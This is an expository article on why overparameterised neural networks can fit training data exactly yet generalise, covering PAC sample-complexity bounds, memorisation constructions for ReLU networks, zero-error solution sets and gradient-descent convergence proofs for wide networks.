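# Why networks with more parameters than data can fit perfectly and still generalise: what PAC bounds say about network width

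## Networks, training error and PAC guarantees

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the function give the right answers on a collection of examples, such as photographs with their correct labels. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, and training often reaches a zero-error solution, which gets every training example right. Large networks often do well on new examples too, although statisticians have traditionally expected a function flexible enough to fit every training example, including errors in the data, to do badly on new ones. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this combination of perfect fit and good performance on new examples benign interpolation, and argue that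 the classical theory of learning cannot account for it. The mismatch already appears in that theory's simplest guarantee, which can be proved in a few lines.

### A small network

Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from two measurements: its colour x₁, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness x₂, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). So there are d = 2 inputs. A network for this job feeds the inputs to a layer of hidden units and then combines their outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the total if the total is positive and zero if it is not. That last operation, max(0, z), makes it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Here is a network with two of them:

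h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

output = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂

A positive output means "good". A mango with colour 0.4 and softness 0.5 gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.1, so the output is 0.15 and the prediction is "good". A mango with colour 0.9 and softness 0.8 gives h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0, so the output is −0.45 and the prediction is "bad". The mangoes that the network classifies as "good" form a diagonal band, neither raw nor rotten. No single straight line across the square of possible mangoes could separate that band from the rest.

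The network is fully connected, meaning every unit takes in the output of every unit in the layer before. Its width m is the number of units in a hidden layer, here 2. Its depth L is the number of layers, but conventions differ on which layers to count. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) counts every layer after the inputs, which gives the mango network L = 2. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) counts only hidden layers, which gives L = 1. We use the textbook's count below.

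The parameters are all the weights and biases. Each hidden unit has d weights and one bias, and the output has m weights and one bias, so with one hidden layer

p = m(d + 1) + (m + 1) = m(d + 2) + 1.

The mango network has p = 9 parameters, and each further hidden unit adds d + 2 = 4. A second hidden layer of the same width adds m(m + 1) parameters, so p then grows faster, roughly with the square of the width once m is large.

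A network's width and depth determine a class of functions, H, which contains every function that some setting of the parameters computes. Training selects one function from H.

### Training error and test error

Suppose the shopper has bought and tasted n mangoes. The training error of a function is the fraction of those n that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new mango from the same source wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The shopper can calculate the training error exactly. Nobody knows the full distribution of mangoes, so the shopper can only estimate the test error, using tasted mangoes kept out of training.

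A low training error alone does not show that a model will generalise. A lookup table that stores the n training mangoes with their labels and returns "bad" for any other mango has zero training error, but it mislabels every good mango outside the training set.

To connect the two errors, the theory needs an assumption about where the data come from. The standard one is that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution, as if each mango were picked at random from the same enormous pile. If the market changes growers in June, a guarantee based on May's mangoes no longer applies. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the single-distribution assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, but point out that the puzzle about large networks does not depend on it. That seems right, because the surprising results are for new examples from the same source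 as the training data.

### What "probably" and "approximately" refer to

Even with that assumption, no learner can be certain of success. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70 per cent of the papayas are tasty and a visitor who tastes only bad ones. The visitor may reasonably conclude that all papayas are bad, and would then be wrong about 70 per cent of them. Such samples are rare but possible. Even a typical sample is finite, so it can miss an uncommon kind of fruit.

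A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, test error is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε, the error rate on new examples that the user will tolerate. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the learner misses that target. It is not the chance that a particular prediction is wrong. Suppose a thousand shoppers each gathered their own sample and trained their own network. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we would expect at least 950 of the networks to be wrong on no more than one new mango in ten.

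The idea comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) used one parameter h to set both numbers. The learner had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and its error could be at most 1/h. Valiant remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise, and later authors adopted two. The original definition also required the learner to run in polynomial time, so its running time could grow no faster than a fixed power of h and of the size of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David separate that computational question from the statistical question of how many examples the guarantee needs, a number called the sample complexity. In their definition, it depends on ε, δ and the class H, and that many examples must be enough for every distribution of examples and every way of labelling them that some function in H matches perfectly.

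### The bound for a finite class

Suppose H is a finite set of functions, fixed before the data are seen, and at least one function in H has zero test error. The learner returns any function in H with zero training error. There is always one to return, because the function with zero test error also fits the training data.

A function is bad if its test error is above ε. A bad function gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the probability that it gets all n right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.000027.

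The calculation applies only to a function chosen in advance, as Livni (2021) explains in the lecture notes *The PAC Model*. The learner picks a function because it fits the sample, so the sample is no longer an independent check on that function. If H contains a million functions with a test error of 0.1, then on average about 27 of them will fit all 100 examples by luck, and the learner could return any of those.

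So the proof has to rule out every bad function at once. The union bound does this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad functions, which gives

P(some bad function fits all n examples) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H| e^(−εn).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

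With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits that many examples has a test error of at most ε. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) prove this in one paragraph of *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, crediting their own earlier work and Vapnik's.

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, which makes the bound more generous than it first looks. For a single function, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 call for 30 examples. For a million functions they call for 169. The logarithm also has a natural reading as a description length. As *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, explains, short strings of bits are enough to name the functions in a small class, while a large class needs long ones. (The bound above treats all functions in H alike; other bounds use a prior, a probability distribution over functions fixed in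 advance, to give some of them shorter names.)

The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the functions that fit, so the guarantee applies equally to the best and the worst of them.

### The numbers for a network

The class of functions that a network can compute is infinite if its parameters can be any real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many values for each parameter. Counting these values to bound the size of the class is what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the "discretization trick". A parameter of 8 bits has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, so p parameters have 2^(8p) possible settings. Some settings compute the same function (swapping the two hidden units of the mango network, along with their weights, doesn't change its output), so |H| is at most 2^(8p) and ln|H| is at most 8p ln 2, or about 5.55p. Recent papers on models with coarse parameters, including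 *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) and *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026), use the same count and measure complexity as bits per parameter times number of parameters.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the requirement becomes

n ≥ (5.55p + 3.0) / 0.1 ≈ 55p + 30.

The nine-parameter mango network needs about 530 mangoes. A network with 1,000 parameters needs about 55,000 examples, and one with a million parameters needs about 55 million. The confidence term is negligible for the two larger networks, since cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million would add only about 110 examples to each total.

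With one hidden layer, p = m(d + 2) + 1, so for a fixed number of inputs the requirement grows in proportion to the width. Each extra hidden unit costs about 55(d + 2) examples. That is a lot for images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For a network that separates the ships from everything else, the bound gives:

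| Width m | Parameters p | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,075 | 171,000 |
| 10 | 30,741 | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 307,401 | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 3,074,001 | 170 million |

Even for a single hidden unit, the formula requires more photographs than the collection holds. The formula also gives an upper limit on the error after training on all 60,000 photographs. This limit is 28 per cent for one hidden unit and 284 per cent for ten, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A bound is vacuous if it permits an error as high as guessing would give.

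Some of this is due to the crudeness of the method. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David acknowledge that the count depends on how the machine stores numbers. With 64 bits per parameter the figures are eight times as large, though the network may behave almost identically. Blumer and colleagues give a case where counting functions greatly overstates how many examples are needed. For rules that draw one flat boundary through d yes-or-no inputs, the count leads to a sample size that grows with d². Using the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) reduces that growth to about d. But a network's VC dimension also generally rises with its number of weights, so the guarantee still depends on the network's size. Coarser parameters don't remove this dependence either. Even at one bit each, the bound still requires about seven examples per parameter, and an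 overparameterised network has less than one.

The assumption that H contains a perfect function also reduces the number of examples the bound requires. Livni lists reasons why this assumption often fails, such as human labelling mistakes. Without it, the learner returns the function with the fewest training errors, and the usual proof requires uniform convergence, meaning that training error must be close to test error for every function in H at once. The sample size then scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples bring the learner within ε of the best function in H. For 1,000 parameters of 8 bits, that raises the requirement from 55,000 examples to about 1.1 million.

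Tightening the constants would not be enough to make this bound useful for large networks. Suppose a network can fit its n training inputs under every possible two-way labelling, as many real networks can, even when the labels are random. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs, and each needs a different function, so |H| is at least 2ⁿ. The proof needs |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ to be below δ, but this quantity is then at least (2(1 − ε))ⁿ, which is 1 or more for every ε up to one half. The bound therefore cannot guarantee an error rate better than a coin toss, however many examples there are, if the network is large enough to fit them all under every labelling. Good test results from such networks don't contradict the theorem, which gives a number of examples that suffices when a learner may succeed with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't explain those results.

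## How large a network must be for zero-error weights to exist

Linear algebra shows that a wide enough network can fit its training inputs under every possible labelling, and later theorems show how much smaller the network can be. In most of these theorems, zero error means that the output equals a target number yᵢ on each of the n training examples. For the mangoes, the targets could be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The theorems cover only whether weights that give zero error exist, not whether training finds them.

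### Solving for the output weights

Fix every weight in the network except the output weights, and set the output bias to zero. Feed in the n training inputs and record the output of each of the m units in the last hidden layer. The result is a table Φ with one row per example and one column per unit. If v is the list of output weights, the network's outputs on the examples are Φv, so zero error means solving

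Φv = y,

which is n linear equations in m unknowns. A solution exists for every y if the n rows of Φ are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. (If the third row were the average of the first two, the third output would have to be the average of the first two outputs, whatever the third label was.) Independent rows require m ≥ n. The labels appear only on the right-hand side, so correct, mistaken and random labels are equally easy to fit.

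Random hidden weights usually make the rows independent. If no two inputs are identical and the hidden weights are drawn from a normal distribution, each of the first n units with a smooth activation such as tanh adds a new independent column with probability 1, because the weights for which it would fail have zero volume. ReLU units are less reliable. Some output zero on every example, and those that are positive on every example act as linear functions of the input, of which at most d + 1 can be independent. But while Φ has fewer than n independent columns, each new random unit has some chance of adding one, so the probability of reaching n approaches 1 with enough spare units.

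Fitting data this way takes many parameters. A network with one hidden layer of n units has p = n(d + 2) + 1 parameters, where d is the input dimension. With one unit for each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million.

### A construction with 2n + d parameters

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, choose the hidden weights deliberately and need far fewer parameters. Their network computes

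output = v₁ max(0, a·x − b₁) + … + vₙ max(0, a·x − bₙ).

All n hidden units share one vector a of d input weights and differ only in their thresholds bⱼ. With the n thresholds and n output weights, the network has 2n + d parameters.

We first project the inputs onto a line. If the inputs are distinct, almost any a gives n different values zᵢ = a·xᵢ. We number the examples so that these values increase, then choose thresholds so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ < … < bₙ < zₙ. Unit j then outputs zero on every example before the j-th and a positive number from the j-th onwards. The table Φ is therefore triangular with a positive diagonal, so we can solve for the output weights one row at a time.

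Take three mangoes with colour and softness (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.8). The first is raw, the second good and the third rotten. With a = (1, 1) and thresholds 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, the hidden units give:

| Mango | z | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Rotten | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first row requires 0.2v₁ = −1, so v₁ = −5. The second requires −4 + 0.5v₂ = 1, so v₂ = 10. The third requires −8 + 13 + 0.5v₃ = −1, so v₃ = −12. The network has 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 parameters and fits all three mangoes exactly. If the shopper had mistakenly recorded the raw mango as good, the same a and thresholds would still work, with output weights 5, −6 and −2.4.

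For the CIFAR-10 training set, 2n + d is 103,072. This figure counts the shared list a only once, whereas an ordinary fully connected layer has separate input weights for every unit. A network can avoid repeating a without sharing weights if its first layer has a single unit that computes a·x, plus a constant to keep it positive, and passes the result to the n threshold units. That network has 3n + d + 2 parameters.

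This construction can require huge output weights when inputs land very close together on the line. Solving for the weights involves dividing by each diagonal entry, and every entry except the first, which has no neighbour below it, is smaller than the gap between two neighbouring projected inputs.

### Fewer units, then fewer parameters

Zhang and colleagues use one hidden unit per example. Baum had already shown in 1988 that about n/d units are enough for two labels, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) recount in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. Baum used threshold units, which output 1 or 0, and assumed that no hyperplane (a flat boundary) passes through more than d of the inputs. A hyperplane through d inputs with the rarer label then misses all the others, and two threshold units can mark off a thin slab around it. At most n/2 inputs have the rarer label,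 so about n/(2d) slabs, or n/d units, cover them. But each unit has its own d input weights, so the number of parameters is still about n.

A second hidden layer reduces the number of units further. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove that a ReLU network with two hidden layers (L = 3) and on the order of √n hidden units can fit most data sets of n points. Two hidden layers of √n units have √n × √n = n connections between them, so the parameter count is again of order n. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, √n is about 224. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units to fit all of these photographs with random labels, at a width far below n.

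Zhang and colleagues also show that their construction can be made deep and narrow. They cut the line into k intervals and handle one interval per layer, which reduces the width to order n/k but leaves the total number of weights at order n + d.

*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gave the first construction with fewer than order n parameters. For inputs separated by a minimum distance, order n^(2/3) parameters are enough. Depth must grow with n, because a ReLU network of fixed depth needs at least order n/log n parameters. Vardi and colleagues then reduced the number to about √n, using a network with at most 12 units per layer and a depth that grows roughly as √n.

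| Result | Hidden units | Parameters | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | n/d | n | two labels, inputs in general position |
| Zhang and colleagues | n | n | distinct inputs, any real labels |
| Yun and colleagues | √n | n | most data sets |
| Park and colleagues | n^(2/3) | n^(2/3) | separated inputs, finitely many labels |
| Vardi and colleagues | √n | √n | separated inputs, finitely many labels |

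The entries are orders of growth and leave out constants, logarithms and the weights on the d inputs. Any network that uses all its inputs has at least d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is already more than √n.

### Packing many labels into one weight

A network with √n parameters can fit n labels only if each parameter carries information about many examples. Like Zhang and colleagues, Vardi and colleagues first project the inputs onto a line. They stretch the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so that rounding down gives each point its own whole number. They then sort the points, split them into about √n groups of about √n points each, and encode each group in two long integers.

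Suppose one group has points at 3, 6 and 9 with labels 1, 0 and 1. In four-bit binary, the positions are 0011, 0110 and 1001. Joined end to end, they form the integer 001101101001, which is 873. The labels form a second integer, 101, which is 5. The network can store each integer as a single weight. Given an input that projects to 6.2, the network selects this group's two integers and extracts the first four bits of 873, which give 3 and do not match the input. The next four bits give 6, which does match, so the network outputs the second bit of 5, which is 0.

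The extraction uses a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. Three ReLU units compute it. After the integer is scaled to between 0 and 1, its first binary digit is 1 exactly when it lies under the falling half of the tent. Applying the function twice gives two narrower tents side by side, and the second digit is 1 when the number lies under a falling side. Each further application gives one more digit.

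Selecting the right pair of integers takes a few layers per group, and extracting their contents takes some layers per point in a group. Because every group uses the same extraction layers, the depth is around √n + √n, rather than the √n × √n that separate layers for each point would require.

Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that width can be traded for depth. The narrow network checks the points in a group one after another, while theirs checks several side by side, which takes more units per layer but fewer layers. For suitable widths m and depths L, (mL)² of order n is enough, as long as the separation and the number of labels are not extreme. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, that could mean width 10 and depth 100, or width 100 and depth 10. A fully connected network has about m²L parameters,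 which here equals n/L, so the deeper version has about 10,000 parameters and the wider one about 100,000.

### What the small networks require

The packed weights need many bits each. A network with fixed connections and p weights of B bits each has at most 2^(pB) settings, so it can fit all 2ⁿ two-way labellings of n points only if pB ≥ n. With 8-bit weights, p must be at least n/8. Vardi and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, order n/B parameters are enough for any B up to √n. The smallest networks therefore store as much information as larger ones, using fewer weights with more bits each. The PAC bound for a finite class depends on the total number of bits, so packing doesn't improve it.

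The constants are large too. By the formulas in Vardi and colleagues' proof, fitting a million evenly spaced points on an interval of length 2 would take roughly 56,000 layers, and some weights would have about 14,000 bits. Vardi and colleagues say they chose simplicity over better constants. Yang and Yang acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to numerical errors, and neither paper shows that training could find such weights. I would treat the √n results as showing what is possible in principle, not as a guide to how large a network should be in practice.

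The labels must also come from a finite list. As the p parameters vary, the n outputs form a set of dimension at most p. If each label can be any real number in an interval, that set must cover an n-dimensional box, which is impossible unless p ≥ n. Yang and Yang give this argument and credit the result to a 2022 paper. When n is much larger than d, the 2n + d construction therefore uses at most about twice the minimum number of parameters for real-valued labels.

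Finally, the inputs must not be too close together. Suppose they all lie inside a ball of radius 1, and let s be the smallest distance between any two of them. The number of bits needed to tell the projected points apart grows with log(1/s), and each extra bit requires more layers. Yang and Yang report a 2026 theorem by Siegel showing that, if s can be as small as e^(−cn) for some constant c, order n parameters are again necessary, even with only two labels. Yang and Yang's own lower bounds cover less extreme cases. For example, they show that (mL)² must be at least of order n or log²(1/s), whichever is smaller.

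The required size also depends on separation in networks of threshold units. *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (Rajput, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2021) improved the known size bounds from exponential in 1/s to almost linear, and proved that some dependence on 1/s is unavoidable.

Photographs are far from the extreme case. Two different CIFAR-10 images differ by at least 1/255 of the brightness range in at least one colour value. When the images are rescaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, they are at least about 1/14,000 apart, and the logarithm of that distance is under 10 in absolute value. By contrast, e^(−n) for 50,000 examples has more than 21,000 zeros after the decimal point.

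### Some set of n inputs, or every set

The lower bound of √n comes from the VC dimension, which is at most of order p² for a ReLU network with p parameters. VC dimension depends only on the most favourable set of points, whereas memorisation capacity, which the constructions above address, requires the network to fit every allowed set of n points under every labelling.

Fitting every set of n points can take far more parameters than fitting some set of n points. Vardi and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Sontag, by which a network with standard activations needs at least (n − 1)/2 parameters to fit all sets of n points in general position. A network with 1,000 parameters might fit some set of around a million points, up to constants, but there is always a set of 2,002 points with a labelling it cannot fit. Requiring a minimum separation between points excludes the sets that need so many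 parameters. Vardi and colleagues' construction then fits all the remaining sets with about as many parameters as the easiest one needs, up to logarithmic factors.

Someone with a particular data set needs neither guarantee, because the network only has to fit those inputs with their actual labels. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, point out that worst-case bounds necessarily grow with n, even though two classes separated by a flat boundary should not need a larger network for a larger sample. They instead bound the network's size by the number of balls needed to cover each class, where the balls can be large far from the other class but must be small near it. Their network treats shifted copies of an image as the same, so a ball that covers an image also covers its shifted copies. This bound can be far below the worst case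 when the classes are well separated, but random labels mix the classes and remove most of that advantage.

All these results require the correct output only at the training inputs. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) require it throughout a ball around each input, and measure the ball's radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs. When ρ is below 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters still suffice for d up to order √n. Larger balls require more parameters. They construct a data set for which the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d units. With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units, whereas Vardi and colleagues' first layer has one. An exact fit at isolated points can take very few parameters because the network's outputs nearby are unconstrained.

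### How many zero-error solutions there are

A network has zero error when its p parameters satisfy n equations, one for each training example. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions. In three unknowns, for example, one equation usually describes a surface and two describe a curve. The zero-error solutions should therefore form a set of dimension p − n.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves this for networks of any architecture whose outputs vary smoothly with their parameters. The result holds "generically", meaning the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. The proof treats the n errors as a map from p-dimensional space to n-dimensional space. By Sard's theorem, almost every point in the target space is regular, and the parameter settings mapped to such a point either form a smooth set of dimension p −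 n or do not exist. If the zero point is not regular, a slight shift in the labels makes it regular. If each label consists of k numbers, as when a network has one output per class, the dimension is p − kn.

Cooper's theorem does not apply directly to ReLU, which has a corner, but for one hidden layer the last-layer argument gives the same dimension for the set of solutions. The m(d + 1) hidden weights and biases can vary freely as long as the rows of Φ stay independent. For each choice of them, the n equations leave m + 1 − n of the m + 1 output parameters free, which brings the total to p − n. For three mangoes and three hidden units, p = 13, so the solutions form a ten-dimensional set.

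Cooper's theorem allows the set of zero-error weights to be empty, so showing that solutions exist takes a separate argument. Cooper gives one for fully connected networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units, using essentially Zhang and colleagues' construction with a smoothed version of ReLU. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to exist even when the last hidden layer is much narrower.

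Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, prove that zero-error weights exist under a different condition. They assume that the input dimension d exceeds n, that every hidden layer has width d, and that the inputs are generic, meaning linearly independent. Their construction works backwards from the labels. At each layer they choose weights and biases that keep the required values in a range where the activation can be inverted (for ReLU, the positive numbers), then calculate what the previous layer must output. This leaves a linear system in the original inputs at the first layer, which has a solution because those inputs are linearly independent. Most of the weights along the way are arbitrary, so there is a continuum of solutions.

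The condition d > n would limit a CIFAR-10 network to 3,071 photographs, and a linear model with no hidden layers can already fit any labels under that condition. Chen and Moore acknowledge that a deep network is "massive overkill" in that regime. Their theorem is useful mainly as a simple setting for studying depth. They argue that depth can make it harder for gradient descent to reach zero error, even when solutions are easy to write down.

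Many of the solutions in these large sets compute the same function. In the mango network, we can replace h₁ with two identical copies and split its output weight of −1 into −t and −(1 − t). Every value of t gives the same output for every mango. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies this kind of duplication when the true labels come from a network of width m* that no narrower network can reproduce. In any network wider than m*, the weight settings obtained by duplicating units or adding units that cancel out form a single connected set. With unlimited data, a modified loss and certain activation functions, the paper finds no other zero-error settings. A finite sample restricts the weights much less, because functions that agree on n examples can differ everywhere else.

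For classification, p − n understates the dimension of the zero-error set. A classifier needs only the right sign on each example, so the n equations become n inequalities. If a setting of the weights satisfies them all strictly, any small enough change to the weights leaves every prediction correct. The zero-error set then has the full dimension p and a positive volume, so weights drawn at random from a normal distribution have some chance, however small, of fitting all the training data.

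## Why gradient descent reaches zero error more easily in wide networks

A wide network has many zero-error solutions, but training still has to find one. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. It may not reach zero, because gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

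### Small networks can be hard to train

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that finding the weights that best fit a training set is NP-hard even for very small networks, as *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) recounts. This means that a fast method for finding those weights would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt such a method exists. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir review further results of this kind in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014). In the worst case, even coming close to the best fit is infeasible, and the training error of a network with a single unit can have exponentially many local minima.

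Some hardness results that specify how fast the running time must grow assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Their proofs no longer hold, but the results may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis.

Blum and Rivest's result applies to a network of fixed size, but someone who only wants good predictions can train a larger one. Livni and colleagues show in an experiment that networks larger than necessary are easier to train. In the extreme case, the last hidden layer has as many units as there are training examples, and the output weights alone can usually fit the data. Finding those weights is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima.

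Extra width makes it easier to fit the training data, but cannot always make it easier to predict new examples. Livni and colleagues cite proofs that, for some data generated by a small network with one hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can predict new examples well. The proofs rest on cryptographic and average-case assumptions and apply to learners using any kind of model, including a much wider network. If the assumptions hold, a wide network can quickly reach zero training error on such data, but it must then predict new examples badly.

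### How the convergence proof works

In practice, training adjusts the hidden weights too, and the problem is then no longer convex. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent still drives the loss to zero if the network is wide enough. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x)].

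Each hidden weight vector wⱼ starts as a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Each output weight aⱼ is chosen at random to be +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The inputs all have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded.

The proof follows the n outputs instead of the weights. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the residual on example i, meaning the error that remains. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the list of residuals r changes according to

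dr/dt = −H r,

where H is an n × n matrix with entries

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of hidden units active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

A unit is active on an input if its output for that input is positive. Hᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the network's output on example j also changes its output on example i. H is the matrix of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues studied in 2018 for infinitely wide networks.

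Two unit-length inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have x₁·x₂ = 0.5. A random unit is active on either one with probability 1/2 and on both with probability 1/3, so in a very wide network the diagonal entries of H are about 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are about 1/6. If both residuals equal 1, correcting each one also reduces the other, and they shrink at a rate of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the residuals are 1 and −1, the corrections partly cancel, and the rate is only 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. These two rates are the eigenvalues of H. Every pair of residuals is a mixture of these two patterns, so the smaller eigenvalue is the slowest possible rate. For inputs only 6 degrees apart, it falls to about 0.02, which is why nearly identical inputs with different labels take a long time to fit.

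Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of H for n examples in an infinitely wide network. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If H never changed, a positive λ₀ would make every pattern of residuals shrink exponentially. But H does change, because units switch on and off for particular examples as their weights move. The rest of the proof shows that H changes little in a wide network.

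At the start of training, each entry of H is an average over m random units, so it is close to its infinite-width value when m is large. If m is of order (n²/λ₀²) ln(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of H is above ¾λ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ.

No single unit has to move far. The factor 1/√m makes each unit's gradient small, but the small changes in many units add up to a large change in the output. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the residuals decay exponentially, and each hidden weight vector moves a total distance of at most order n/(λ₀√m).

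H depends on the hidden weights only through which units are active. A unit whose weights move a distance R can switch on or off for an example only if w·x started within R of zero. Since w·x initially has a standard normal distribution, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. In a wide network R is small, so few units switch and H stays close to its starting value.

This reasoning looks circular, because the weights staying close and the residuals decaying each depend on the other. A proof by contradiction avoids the problem. Suppose some weight vector eventually reaches the largest distance at which H is still safe, and consider the first time this happens. H was safe until then, so the bound on how far the weights travel applied. For large enough m, that bound is smaller than the distance supposedly reached, so no weight vector can ever reach it.

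The sum of squared residuals then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). With discrete steps of a small enough size η, each step multiplies this sum by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

The required width comes from comparing the two distances. The proof can tolerate travel of order δλ₀/n², while the weights may travel up to order n/(λ₀√(δm)). The second is below the first when m is at least of order

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³).

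For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ units. Dividing by λ₀⁴ and δ³ raises the figure further because both are below 1.

The guaranteed rate of decay does not depend on m, so the theorem shows that a wide enough network reaches zero error, but not that a wider one gets there faster. In an experiment with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions and random labels, Du and colleagues found that in wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer units switched, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. They suggest that the loss falls faster because H is more stable in a wider network and so has a larger smallest eigenvalue. For n = 1,000 the theorem requires around 10¹⁸ units, far more than any experiment could use, so the mechanism seems to operate well below the widths the proof covers.

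### How much width the theorems require

Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, count parameters instead of units. They again train only the hidden weights, so the parameter count p is md. For smooth activations and inputs drawn at random from a sphere, they prove that p of order n² is enough, provided n lies between d and a constant times d². For ReLU units, the requirement rises to order n⁴/d². With CIFAR-10's n and d, and ignoring constants, these results require about 810,000 smooth units or 220 million ReLU units.

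Much of this improvement depends on the random inputs being spread evenly in all directions, which photographs are not. If the only assumption is that no input comes within a distance s of another input or of its mirror image through the origin, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result requires at least order n⁹/s⁴ ReLU units. This is still fewer than Du and colleagues' n⁶/λ₀⁴ requires under the same assumption, because separation alone guarantees only that λ₀ is at least of order s/n², and substituting that value gives n¹⁴/s⁴.

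Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, make the requirement depend on the labels as well. They study classification, where only the sign of the output matters, and use the logistic loss. A wide network is nearly linear in small changes to its weights. They assume that, in the infinitely wide version, some bounded change to the hidden weights would give every example the right sign with a margin of at least γ. The required width is then of order

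(ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε)) / γ⁸,

where ε is here the target for the training loss. For a fixed margin, this grows only as a power of ln n.

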